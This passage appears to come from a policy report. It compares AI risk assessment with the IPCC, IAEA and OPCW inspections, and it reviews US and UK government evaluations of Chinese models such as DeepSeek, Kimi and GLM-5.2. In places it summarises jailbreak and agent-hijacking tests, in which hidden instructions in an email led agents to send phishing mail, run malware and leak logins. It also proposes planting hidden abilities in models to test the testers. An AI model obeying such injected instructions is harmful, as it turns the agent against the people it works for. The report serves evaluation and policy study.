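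The dispute then spread to the budget, because a spending plan can favour one timetable over another. In early December governments agreed on a partial budget for 2027 and again put off a decision on the timetable. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that fewer than ten African countries could take part in the meeting because it was online and many lacked reliable electricity or internet access. The rule that gives every government ownership of the text also lets a few delay the whole report, and when money runs short, the countries that most needed persuading can be the first to drop out.

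### Evidence that ages in months

Climate evidence accumulates over decades and most of it is public, whereas an AI model may be obsolete within a year and its developer holds much of the evidence about it. The IPCC's two main reviews together take about 16 weeks, not counting any rewriting or approval, while UK AISI can finish a quick automated evaluation in one or two weeks. An AI panel that copied the whole IPCC procedure would often describe models that were no longer in use.

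For an AI risk assessment, governments could negotiate the questions and the standards of evidence every few years, and let the authors publish findings in between without line-by-line approval. Even the standards would be difficult to settle. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, found no consensus on the best way to estimate the risks of advanced AI. It recommends independent evaluation, different levels of disclosure for different readers, and institutions that keep risk estimates up to date. Publishing reviewers' comments with the authors' replies, and having a written procedure for correcting errors, would take much less time than government approval and be easier to adopt from the IPCC.

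Company evidence needs stricter handling. The IPCC lets authors use some unpublished material if reviewers can see it. The same rule would let AI companies show sensitive test results to a few vetted reviewers, but would exclude results that only the company had seen. The IPCC also restricts who can take part in the approval session. Industry and environmental groups could intervene there until a 1995 meeting at which an American industry group, the Global Climate Coalition, appeared to be working with the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations to slow the proceedings. The panel then curtailed the groups' role, though they can still nominate authors and comment on drafts. AI companies could likewise supply evidence and review drafts without helping to settle the final wording. They could still quietly shape the report by withholding evidence, unless the authors published a list of what they had requested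 and been refused.

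## Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors

An AI company that gives evidence to an expert panel can leave out whatever would embarrass it. Governments with secret weapons programmes have long done the same, and other governments have set up inspectorates to look for what they omit. The best known is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in Vienna in 1957. It promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its findings can influence a decision to go to war, so governments often have strong reasons to dispute them.

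### How the IAEA checks a country's account

Nuclear inspectors begin by checking a plant's records against measurements of its material. Suppose a plant starts the year with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg. It should then hold 1,020 kg, so if the inspectors measure 1,012 kg, 8 kg are unaccounted for. Measurement error could easily explain the gap if the measurements are typically off by 5 kg, but if they are typically off by only 1 kg, the operator needs to explain it.

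Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor sites between visits. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it doesn't keep anyone out. If the seal is intact, inspectors don't have to measure everything again. In December 2002 they checked a sealed uranium store at Tuwaitha in Iraq. They counted and weighed the items, checked the tags and measured the enrichment (the share of the uranium that is the type that can fuel a bomb). They found no discrepancies, according to the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003).

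Bookkeeping cannot detect material that a state never declared. To find it, inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton and look for stray particles, a method they improvised with cotton towels at a bombed Iraqi plant in the 1990s. The IAEA's *Swipe Check* reports that the agency's laboratory, which can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of uranium or plutonium, removes the names of the country and site from each sample before sending the samples to national laboratories, including Russian and American ones. It also mixes in samples whose contents it already knows, to catch any laboratory that measures badly. The agency needs outside laboratories because its own had capacity for no more than a fifth of the swipes, according to *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL)*.

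A Russian laboratory that wanted to protect an ally, or an American one that wanted to incriminate an enemy, would not know which sample to falsify. The method therefore provides some of the benefit of assessors with opposed interests without requiring trust in any of them. However, the laboratories can establish only what is on the cotton, and the state can still dispute how it got there.

The director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency reports to a board of 35 governments, which can find a state in breach of its obligations and refer it to the UN Security Council. Governments with allies and enemies therefore decide how to respond to the inspectors' measurements.

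### Money, staff and tips

Member governments of the International Atomic Energy Agency pay compulsory contributions, based largely on national income, towards a regular budget of more than €400 million a year. The United States pays about a quarter. It and other states also volunteer money, equipment and experts, which adds to their influence. But no single government sets the agency's budget, unlike that of the American AI testing centre, which Congress sets.

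Nuclear inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose statute forbids them to take instructions from governments. When nuclear inspections in Iraq resumed in 2002, the IAEA had to hire quickly and drew on lists of experts from states, the European Commission and the League of Arab States. A separate UN commission, which had searched for Iraq's other weapons in the 1990s, relied heavily on staff lent by governments. American intelligence used the commission to spy on Iraq, as Iraq had long complained. The commission's successor, UNMOVIC, employed its own staff.

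Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard safeguards agreement, a state can object to a particular inspector, and the agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals obstruct the work, the director general can take the matter to the board. The right to object reassures a state that fears spies, but the state can also use it to exclude the inspectors who know its plants best. In September 2023 Iran barred several experienced inspectors who, by the agency's account, made up about a third of the core group assigned to the country. An AI company might reasonably want a similar right to refuse a tester who had just left a competitor, but it could abuse that right in the same way.

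The agency has no spies, so it depends on states for tips about secret sites. Those states usually have a stake in what inspectors find. During the Iraq inspections, the agency repeatedly asked for information it could act on and received little.

### What the inspectors found in Iraq

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Inspectors arrived the next month. Louis Charbonneau, who covered the inspections for Reuters, recalled in BusinessLIVE (2023) that senior UN officials were then inclined to believe the American allegations, and that some were convinced they would find a "smoking gun".

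In less than four months, the IAEA carried out 237 inspections, most of them unannounced, at 148 locations in Iraq. Iraq let the inspectors into every site they asked to see, including presidential compounds. The inspectors had more trouble getting Iraqi scientists to talk freely. Of the 17 people the agency chose to interview under its new powers, only two agreed to speak alone and without a tape recorder.

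The main American evidence was Iraq's attempt to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. Most American agencies thought they were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, partly because Iraq had specified such precise dimensions. Iraq said they were for rockets. The inspectors collected design documents, purchase records and committee minutes, and worked out that Iraqi engineers had copied the measurements from a few imported rockets and then kept adjusting them when their own rockets worked badly. IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council on 7 March 2003, in his report *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, that the tubes were unlikely to be for centrifuges.

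There were also documents that appeared to record a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. President Bush had told Congress in January that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. According to Charbonneau, the agency waited weeks for Washington to hand over the documents. Jacques Baute, who led its Iraq team, needed only a couple of hours to see that they were wrong, as he recalls in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews from an American government laboratory.

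The agency compared the papers with genuine letters from Niger's government and found faults in the letterheads, stamps, signatures and official titles. One document cited an outdated law. The papers also mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday. CNN (2003) reported that a letter dated October 2000 carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office more than a decade earlier. Outside experts agreed with the agency, and ElBaradei told the Security Council that the documents were "not authentic".

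A hostile reader could check that the uranium contract was forged without trusting the IAEA. The agency also avoided claiming too much. It pointed out that the forgery did not prove that Iraq had never tried to import uranium, and ElBaradei said only that three months of inspections had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme.

### Why Washington was not persuaded

On 16 March Vice President Dick Cheney said in NBC News' *Interview with Vice-President Dick Cheney* (2003) that "Mr. ElBaradei frankly is wrong", arguing that the agency had consistently underestimated or missed what Iraq was doing. This was a fair criticism of the 1980s, when inspectors mostly checked what states had declared. Baute's *Timeline Iraq* treats the limitations of that period as well known. But after 1991 the inspectors gained much wider powers and spent years dismantling Iraq's programme. American intelligence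 had also underestimated Iraq, judging in November 1990 that it would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. Cheney mentioned a similar underestimate in the interview but still trusted the CIA.

A report that inspectors found nothing is also weak evidence for anyone who thinks the target is good at hiding. Suppose an official is 80% sure that Iraq has a secret programme and believes that inspectors would find such a programme 70% of the time. If they find nothing, the official's belief should fall to about 55%:

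(0.80 × 0.30) / (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 1) ≈ 0.55.

If the official thinks that inspectors would find a hidden programme only 10% of the time, the official's belief that one exists falls only to 78%. The inspectors can be honest in both cases. To persuade this official, they would have to show how likely they were to find a programme if there was one.

Some American analysts went further and treated evidence against a programme as evidence for it, reasoning by which no inspection could have cleared Iraq. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of the US presidential commission's 2005 report, describes how they dismissed Iraq's explanation that the tubes were for rockets as a "cover story". The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

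The United States invaded within two weeks of ElBaradei's report. More than 1,200 British and American experts, who could go anywhere they wanted, then searched the country, according to the Acronym Institute. They found no evidence that Iraq had tried to rebuild a nuclear weapons capability after 1991. The WMD Commission concluded that the American assessments of Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons "were all wrong". The US government had held copies of the Niger papers since October 2002, and the State Department had warned of doubts about them that month. The CIA did not withdraw the reports based on them until April 2003.

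The commission found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their judgments. Baute suspects that the analysts shaped their work to please their superiors, which could happen without any pressure. The Energy Department had correctly doubted that the tubes were for centrifuges, but one of its analysts told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting".

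The agency was right about Iraq, but its findings did not stop the war. They may have had more influence elsewhere, since the Security Council never passed the second resolution that Washington wanted, but several governments would probably have opposed the war anyway. Being right did not win over everyone later, either. After the commission reported, some nuclear specialists called for greater reliance on UN inspectors, according to a press report reposted by the Global Policy Forum. But in an interview excerpted in Iran Watch's *Meet the Press Interview with Dick Cheney, US Vice President (Excerpts)*, when told that ElBaradei had been right about Iraq, Cheney replied, "I haven't looked at it". Baute's interviewer thought that the Niger affair had even revived member states' suspicion of the agency's use of intelligence, although the agency had caught the forgery.

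### A leaked cable and unsigned evidence

The Japanese diplomat Yukiya Amano succeeded ElBaradei in December 2009. A year later WikiLeaks published an American diplomatic cable from shortly before he took office. As the Institute for Policy Studies quotes it, Amano told the American ambassador that he was "solidly in the US court on every key strategic decision", including those on Iran. He added that he would have to make concessions to developing countries, which expected him to be fair-minded and independent.

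The cable was an American diplomat's account of the conversation, and Amano had an obvious reason to flatter the agency's largest funder. Fox News' *UN Nuke Chief Attacks Iran's Lack of Cooperation* reported that he declined to discuss the cable and called his investigation of Iran factual and objective. But Gulf News' *Disclosure puts IAEA head and Iran on collision path* observed that the cable made Tehran's accusation of bias more credible. Even an assessor with a protected budget and careful laboratories can lose a rival's trust because of what its head says in private.

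If Amano did favour Washington, American officials should have found his later reports in Iran's favour especially persuasive. After Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, his inspectors repeatedly reported that it was keeping to them. President Trump left the agreement in 2018 anyway. American officials mostly objected to the deal's terms, not the agency's measurements, so they could believe the inspectors and still act against the agreement.

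The agency also had to decide how far to trust intelligence from Iran's opponents. From 2005 it examined papers that appeared to describe Iranian weapons research up to 2003. Iran called them forgeries, and its ambassador pointed out that they carried no security markings, Common Dreams (2009) reported. An unnamed official told the outlet that this was "not a killer argument", because the states that supplied the papers might have removed the markings. Common Dreams' *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (2009) criticized the agency for not asking whether the states had done so, and contrasted this with its scrutiny of the Niger papers.

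The missing markings don't show that the papers were forged, but the complaint about unequal scrutiny is harder to dismiss. The agency answered part of it in November 2011, when it reported that it found the material credible overall and had compared information from more than ten states with its own findings. Iran could not check this fully because some states would not let the agency hand over copies of the documents they had supplied. Ten sources are also less convincing if several got their information from the same place.

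Physical evidence can make the origin of a tip less important. In 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, who had a strong interest in the outcome, publicly accused Iran of storing nuclear material at a warehouse in Turquzabad, near Tehran. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors took swipe samples there the following year, and laboratories found particles of processed uranium in them. Iran never explained the particles to the agency's satisfaction, and at one point suggested sabotage. The particles do not prove that everything Netanyahu said was true, but they are evidence that does not depend on trusting him.

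### The attacks on Iran and the end of access

On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations, mainly because it had failed for years to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Nineteen governments voted in favour, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, and eleven abstained. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June.

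Iran accused the agency of complicity, saying its report had prepared the way for the war. Rafael Grossi, who had succeeded Amano in 2019, replied that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb and that its report could not justify an attack. The vote gave the attackers an official finding to cite, but it is unlikely to have caused the operation, which Israel had plainly planned for much longer than a day. Iran soon passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

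Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that as of 19 November 2026 inspectors had not entered the bombed sites since June 2025, and Iran had not said what had happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. A second war had begun in February 2026. In the previous quarter the agency had inspected only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. The United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" about the uranium. Seals and cameras are of little use after such a gap, so inspectors would have to find and measure the material again.

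Iran says that monitoring talks cannot proceed while it is under threat, but that it will resume its obligations when conditions allow, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Its ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, argued that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. Grossi told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that in November the agency suggested Iran begin with "incremental steps".

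Iran's fear is reasonable, because an exact account of where the uranium is would also be a list of targets. But a state that wanted to hide the material would give the same explanation, so the Western governments' fear is reasonable too. To resolve this, the agency would need to promise Iran that nobody will use its findings to plan an attack. It has no power to make that promise, however good its measurements are.

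### Dissent inside the chemical weapons body

Doubts about one report by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) came from inside the organisation. In April 2018 an attack killed more than 40 people in Douma, a Syrian town then held by rebels. The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government and bombed Syrian targets before OPCW inspectors had reached the site. In March 2019 the inspectors reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon, but their mandate did not allow them to say who was responsible.

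Two months later, an internal engineering assessment leaked. It concluded that the two gas cylinders were more likely placed by hand than dropped from the air, which would point away from the government, the only side with aircraft. WikiLeaks then published an email in which another inspector complained that managers had misrepresented the team's findings in an early draft. Russia, Syria's ally, presented the leaks as proof that the OPCW had bent to Western pressure.

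The OPCW answered that one of the two dissenters had only a supporting role and that the other had left before the team did most of its analysis. It also said that outside experts had studied the cylinders. In January 2023 a separate OPCW team, which did have the power to assign blame, considered and rejected the theory that someone had staged the scene. It concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders.

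That later investigation is stronger evidence about Douma than a leaked draft. But the leaks persuaded people who already distrusted the organisation, because the dissenters worked there and seemed to have nothing to gain. The OPCW might have limited the damage by publishing the engineer's argument in 2019 alongside its reasons for rejecting it. A state AI assessor whose testers disagree about a model can also choose whether to publish the dissent, which its staff could leak if it doesn't.

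### An IAEA for AI

Two competent laboratories that measure the same uranium particle should get nearly the same answer, but competent teams testing the same AI model may not, because the scores depend on how much effort each team puts into elicitation. The company can also alter the model or its safeguards between tests. A developer can therefore dispute a finding, sometimes correctly, by saying that the testers used the wrong version or set it up badly.

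The difficulty is greatest when the testers report that a model is safe. If they find that a model can break into a certain kind of computer system, a doubter with access to the same version can try to repeat the demonstration. If they find that it cannot, they are in the position of the inspectors in Iraq, and the value of their report depends on how likely they were to find the ability if it existed. To estimate that likelihood, an assessor could adapt the IAEA's practice of sending known samples to its laboratories. It could give each testing team a model with a deliberately planted hidden ability and publish how often the teams found it. The agency's anonymous labels would be harder to copy, since testers can often recognise a model from the way it writes.

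Proposals for an international AI agency mostly avoid this problem by having the agency inspect how companies train models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out one of the more detailed versions. The agency would write safety standards, monitor whether companies and states followed them, and help countries share the benefits of AI. It would grow out of the existing network of national AI institutes and might eventually audit data centres. Such audits would be closer to the IAEA's uranium accounting than model evaluations are, because chips and electricity can be counted.

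Critics object that governments agreed in 1957 that nuclear weapons were dangerous but do not agree now about advanced AI. Belfield replies that the main powers already accept that advanced AI could threaten national security, and that model evaluations will supply the missing evidence. This reply is partly circular, because more evaluations will not bring rival governments to agree if they do not believe one another's results.

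Another objection is that AI is software, which is far easier to copy and hide than uranium. Belfield accepts this for a finished model but not for its training, which needs huge, expensive data centres. This reply was stronger for the largest training runs of 2024 than it is for all the risks an assessor must now consider. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computing power, and Belfield concedes that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms made large training runs less important. Counting chips also doesn't help once a company has released a model for anyone to download.

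Some critics also call the IAEA itself a failure. Belfield answers that most assessments consider it remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards and detecting breaches, and that 92% of UN members belong to it. The Iraq case supports this defence, since the agency's methods worked and its conclusion was correct. The Iran case makes the defence harder to sustain, because the agency measured Iran's declared uranium closely until June 2025 but then lost track of it, as it could neither protect the sites nor force Iran to let inspectors in.

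An AI agency would therefore need to give doubtful states a reason to keep letting it in. Belfield suggests allowing only countries with a certified system of regulation to import advanced chips. That might work for a country that depends on American chips and expects to keep receiving them. But the United States already restricts China's supply, so China might see the scheme as the same export controls under an international name unless joining brought it more chips than it gets now. Companies would also need reassurance. If a government used the results of a voluntary test to ban a model, other developers would have reason to refuse the next test.

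Belfield also describes a much less intrusive first step, in which an agency would check whether companies have published the safety policies they promised and compare those policies with independent testers' findings. The agency would not need access to a data centre or a secret model, and a sceptic in Beijing or California could review the same documents.

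## American government tests of Chinese AI models

American testers can examine most of the leading Chinese models without the companies' cooperation, because the developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the US centre published six reports on Chinese models, one jointly with UK AISI. The centre had an obvious stake in the results, but the Chinese companies and their government could check much of the work.

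President Trump's AI Action Plan directs the centre to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, as NIST noted when it announced the first report. The centre must also assess "malign foreign influence" from the use of adversaries' AI, so part of the answer was already implicit in its instructions.

### DeepSeek, September 2025

The first report compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some built with universities and other federal agencies. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost all of them. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI also found that one American model did similar work at a 35% lower cost on average. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and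 Cost Concerns* points out that the cost comparison paired V3.1 with a smaller American model, and that CAISI acknowledged the limits of this.

Besides the jailbreak test, which produced the 94% figure, CAISI tested for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email, that a model reads while working for another person. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to obey the hidden instructions. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

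Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) reports that CAISI wrote its own test for political content because no standard one existed. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones, though the underlying rates are less dramatic. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that on one set of questions, DeepSeek's V3.1 matched such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models.

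Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the tests as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". News coverage then dropped some of the qualifications. Tom's Hardware wrote that the American models had won every test and cost around 35% less to run, although NIST had claimed a win on almost every benchmark and a 35% saving for one model.

In Washington, the report pleased people who already agreed with it. Representative Darin LaHood hoped it would win support for a bill banning DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies told Axios that it "confirms what people have long warned". Neither reaction shows that the report changed anyone's mind. A reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware article called it political spin and cited the administration's control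 over government departments. One comment proves little, but it is the reaction one would expect when a minister's boast appears above a table of results.

### Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro

The next two announcements did not quote a minister. In December 2025, CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released a month earlier. CAISI compared the model with GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss and three DeepSeek models on eight benchmarks, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. Kimi was behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 on hacking and software tasks. It solved 56% of the problems on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software faults, compared with 63% for GPT-5 and 67% for Opus 4. But it scored 93% on one mathematics contest, compared with 92% for GPT-5.

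CAISI's summary called Kimi "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, "in particular" in hacking and mathematics, which a reader could take to mean that Kimi had improved least in those fields. The scores in the same report suggest that it improved most there. Kimi gained 14 points on one of the two hacking tests and about 7 on each of the two mathematics tests, but less than 5 on every other test. Because CAISI published the table of scores, a hostile reader can correct the summary without running any tests.

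CAISI's report on Kimi had no hijacking or jailbreak tests, but it measured political content in four languages. Kimi agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI called the model "highly censored" in Chinese, although the test measured how often it agreed with the party, not how often it refused to discuss something. CAISI warned against comparing the new scores directly with the old ones because it had expanded its set of questions since September.

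The report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, compared the model with two leading American models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, and with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. It did not cover security or political content.

| Benchmark | Public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three mathematics contests | Yes | 96–97% | 92–95% | 96–100% |
| FrontierScience (olympiad and research-level science) | Yes | 74% | 72% | 79% |
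| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Yes | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | No | 46% | 63% | 79% |

CAISI also reversed its 2025 finding on cost. V4 Pro was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. This finding probably runs against CAISI's interests, since its job includes promoting American technology. The report gave it much less attention than the estimate that V4 Pro was "about 8 months" behind.

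### How test scores become eight months

CAISI's formula estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulty together, so it accounts for how hard each model's test was. If two models each solve 50 out of 100 tasks, but the second model's tasks are ones that most strong models fail, the formula gives the second model a higher ability estimate. This lets CAISI compare models that took different tests, provided the tests overlap enough. CAISI used 16 benchmarks and 35 models, including older models that were the most capable of their time.

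V4 Pro scored 800 points, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On this scale, a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving should be solved by Opus 4.6 about 76% of the time and by GPT-5.5 about 93% of the time.

CAISI then plotted the models' ability against their release dates and drew one line through the best American models and another through the best Chinese ones. V4 Pro was close in ability to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, and the Chinese line generally trailed the American one by about the same amount of time.

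To see how much the choice of tests matters, suppose a Chinese company releases a model in September, and American companies have released models in January, May and September.

| Model | Mathematics | Software |
|---|---|---|
| American, January | 80% | 40% |
| American, May | 90% | 60% |
| American, September | 95% | 80% |
| Chinese, September | 90% | 40% |

The Chinese model matches the May release on mathematics, which puts it four months behind, and the January release on software, which puts it eight months behind. Its plain average across the two is 65%, a third of the way from January's 60% to May's 75%, which puts it about 6.7 months behind. If the list had three mathematics tests for every software test, the gap would be 5.6 months. CAISI's method is more sophisticated than an average, but someone still has to choose the tests. Giving each field equal weight at least stopped the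 three mathematics contests from counting three times.

The real results follow a similar pattern. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics contests and on FrontierScience, and was one point behind on GPQA-Diamond. Those tests alone would put it roughly level with a model about two months older, as DeepSeek's own choice of tests also suggested. The longer lag comes mainly from the tests of hacking, software and abstract puzzles.

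The published margin of error does not include the effect of the choice of tests. CAISI scored V4 Pro at 800 points, plus or minus 28. Opus 4.6 came out about six months after GPT-5 and scored about 200 points more, so American models were gaining roughly 33 points a month. At that pace, 28 points is less than a month of progress, whereas the choice of tests moved the estimate by about six months.

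CAISI's choice of tests also changed between reports. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) left out abstract reasoning, a field in which DeepSeek V4 Pro had trailed Opus 4.6 by 17 points. The report matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, which puts China two months closer than in the DeepSeek report. Some of that apparent gain may come from dropping the abstract reasoning test. The change probably helped the Chinese model, so it doesn't look like manipulation, but it does limit what CAISI's advance commitment for DeepSeek V4 Pro can prove.

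### Objections and replies

DeepSeek's defenders could object that V4 Pro's two largest deficits against Opus 4.6 were on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, the two tests whose questions outsiders cannot see. CAISI wrote PortBench itself and had promised a detailed description but not yet published it. CAISI would probably reply that the public tests overstate V4 Pro's ability because their questions may have leaked into its training data. The scores are consistent with both explanations, so they cannot show which is correct.

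CTF-Archive-Diamond, a benchmark that CAISI has made public, makes the results a little more credible. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 on it by 14 points, nearly as much as on the secret tests, so the gap doesn't depend entirely on tests that nobody else can run. This also suggests that leaked questions are not the whole explanation, and that V4 Pro may simply be worse at long tasks with tools. However, CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from only some of the 285 puzzles, which weakens the evidence. The other secret test, ARC-AGI-2, comes from a private foundation, so a sceptic would have to distrust two organisations, though both are American.

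Another complaint is that testers may not get the best performance from a foreign model. CAISI's reports address this better than one might expect. For example, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics using a prompt from the developer, Z.ai. Without it, scores were 5 to 10% lower. A less careful tester could easily have reported the lower scores without noticing that the prompt made a difference.

The first report was poorly timed because DeepSeek released a newer model, V3.2, in the same week, as Tom's Hardware noted. CAISI later became faster, and the joint British and American assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared a week after the model's release on 16 July 2026. The faster schedule meant a narrower set of tests, and the assessors warned that K3's overall score rested on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

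Differences in how CAISI ran the models are harder to explain in a headline. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, it tested the abilities of the leading American models with the companies' outer safeguards switched off. This is the right way to find out what a model can do, but most customers cannot use the models that way. When CAISI tested safeguards, it switched the American filters back on and ran the Chinese models without any, since people who download a model don't have to add them. CAISI disclosed both choices and warned that tests through the Chinese companies' own services might give different results, especially for security.

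A Chinese company could reasonably complain that this compares a finished American product with a bare Chinese model. CAISI could reply that the company chose to release the bare model. The figures are therefore a fair measure of what a criminal can download, but a less fair measure of how carefully Z.ai runs its own service.

Agreement is least likely on political content, because CAISI marks models down for agreeing with the Communist Party. Mixing these scores with hacking tests may also lead Chinese readers to dismiss the technical results. The 2026 reports on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 left political content out, which should make those readers less likely to dismiss them.

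CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2's security were also mixed, which makes it harder to accuse the centre of simply disparaging Chinese AI. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the model, and it seemed to resist further attacks better than other open models, though less well than closed American ones. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used a jailbreak. But it never refused to help build working attacks when the request was presented as a technical task, and it answered more sensitive biological questions than the American models.

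### Other estimates of the gap

In July 2026, UK AISI made its own estimate for hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier closed models. One part used 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. The other used cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must break into step by step. The main range has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI concluded that the leading open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

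| Model and tester | What the tests covered | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, on DeepSeek's choice of tests | General ability | About 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI | General ability | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | About 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, UK AISI | Main cyber range | More than 7 |
| GLM-5.2, CAISI | General ability | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2, CAISI | Hacking | About 4 |
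| GLM-5.2, UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2, UK AISI | Main cyber range | Just under 7 |

The two institutes used different hacking tasks, but both found GLM-5.2 about as capable as Opus 4.6, at least on UK AISI's short tasks. This agreement adds some credibility to the finding, but it would add more if the testers came from opposing sides or shared fewer tools. The institutes are close allies, and CAISI ran its agent tests with Inspect, software that UK AISI provides, so a flaw in Inspect could affect both sets of results.

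UK AISI considered its cyber ranges weaker evidence than its short tasks, because it had fewer ranges and couldn't tell whether a model had stopped for lack of hacking skill or lack of planning. It also thought its methods slightly understated what open models could do, because it had not tuned them for the best performance. That matters to defenders, who want to know how long they have before criminals can download models with today's most advanced abilities.

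Measuring the gap in months can also obscure how far ahead the leading models are. It gives the age of the American model that a Chinese one has matched, but not how much American models have improved since. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind on hacking, yet the model scored 21% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning software flaws into working attacks, compared with 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In the later joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 scored 32% and never gained full control of a target in 41 tasks, while the most capable American models did so in 20 on average. GLM-5.2 scored 24% in that test, about three points more than CAISI had reported a week earlier, so the same institution's figures for the same model can vary slightly.

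Others measure the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the test was. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 points on GPQA-Diamond, where both scored at least 90%, but by 34 points on PortBench. A state newspaper can therefore report the small gap and an American minister the large one, with both figures accurate.

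Estimates of the gap between open and closed models don't quite measure the gap between Chinese and American models, because American companies release open models too. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data putting the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. Benchmarks may also miss part of the competition. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, argues that Chinese companies could gain an advantage by collecting data from factories and robots, even if American models keep their lead on tests.

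### Chinese reactions

The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, covered the joint test of Kimi K3 the day after it appeared. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported the scores without disputing them and presented them as a challenge to Washington's "brewing anxiety" about Chinese open models. By that argument, Kimi K3's poor hacking score gives American officials less reason to restrict it.

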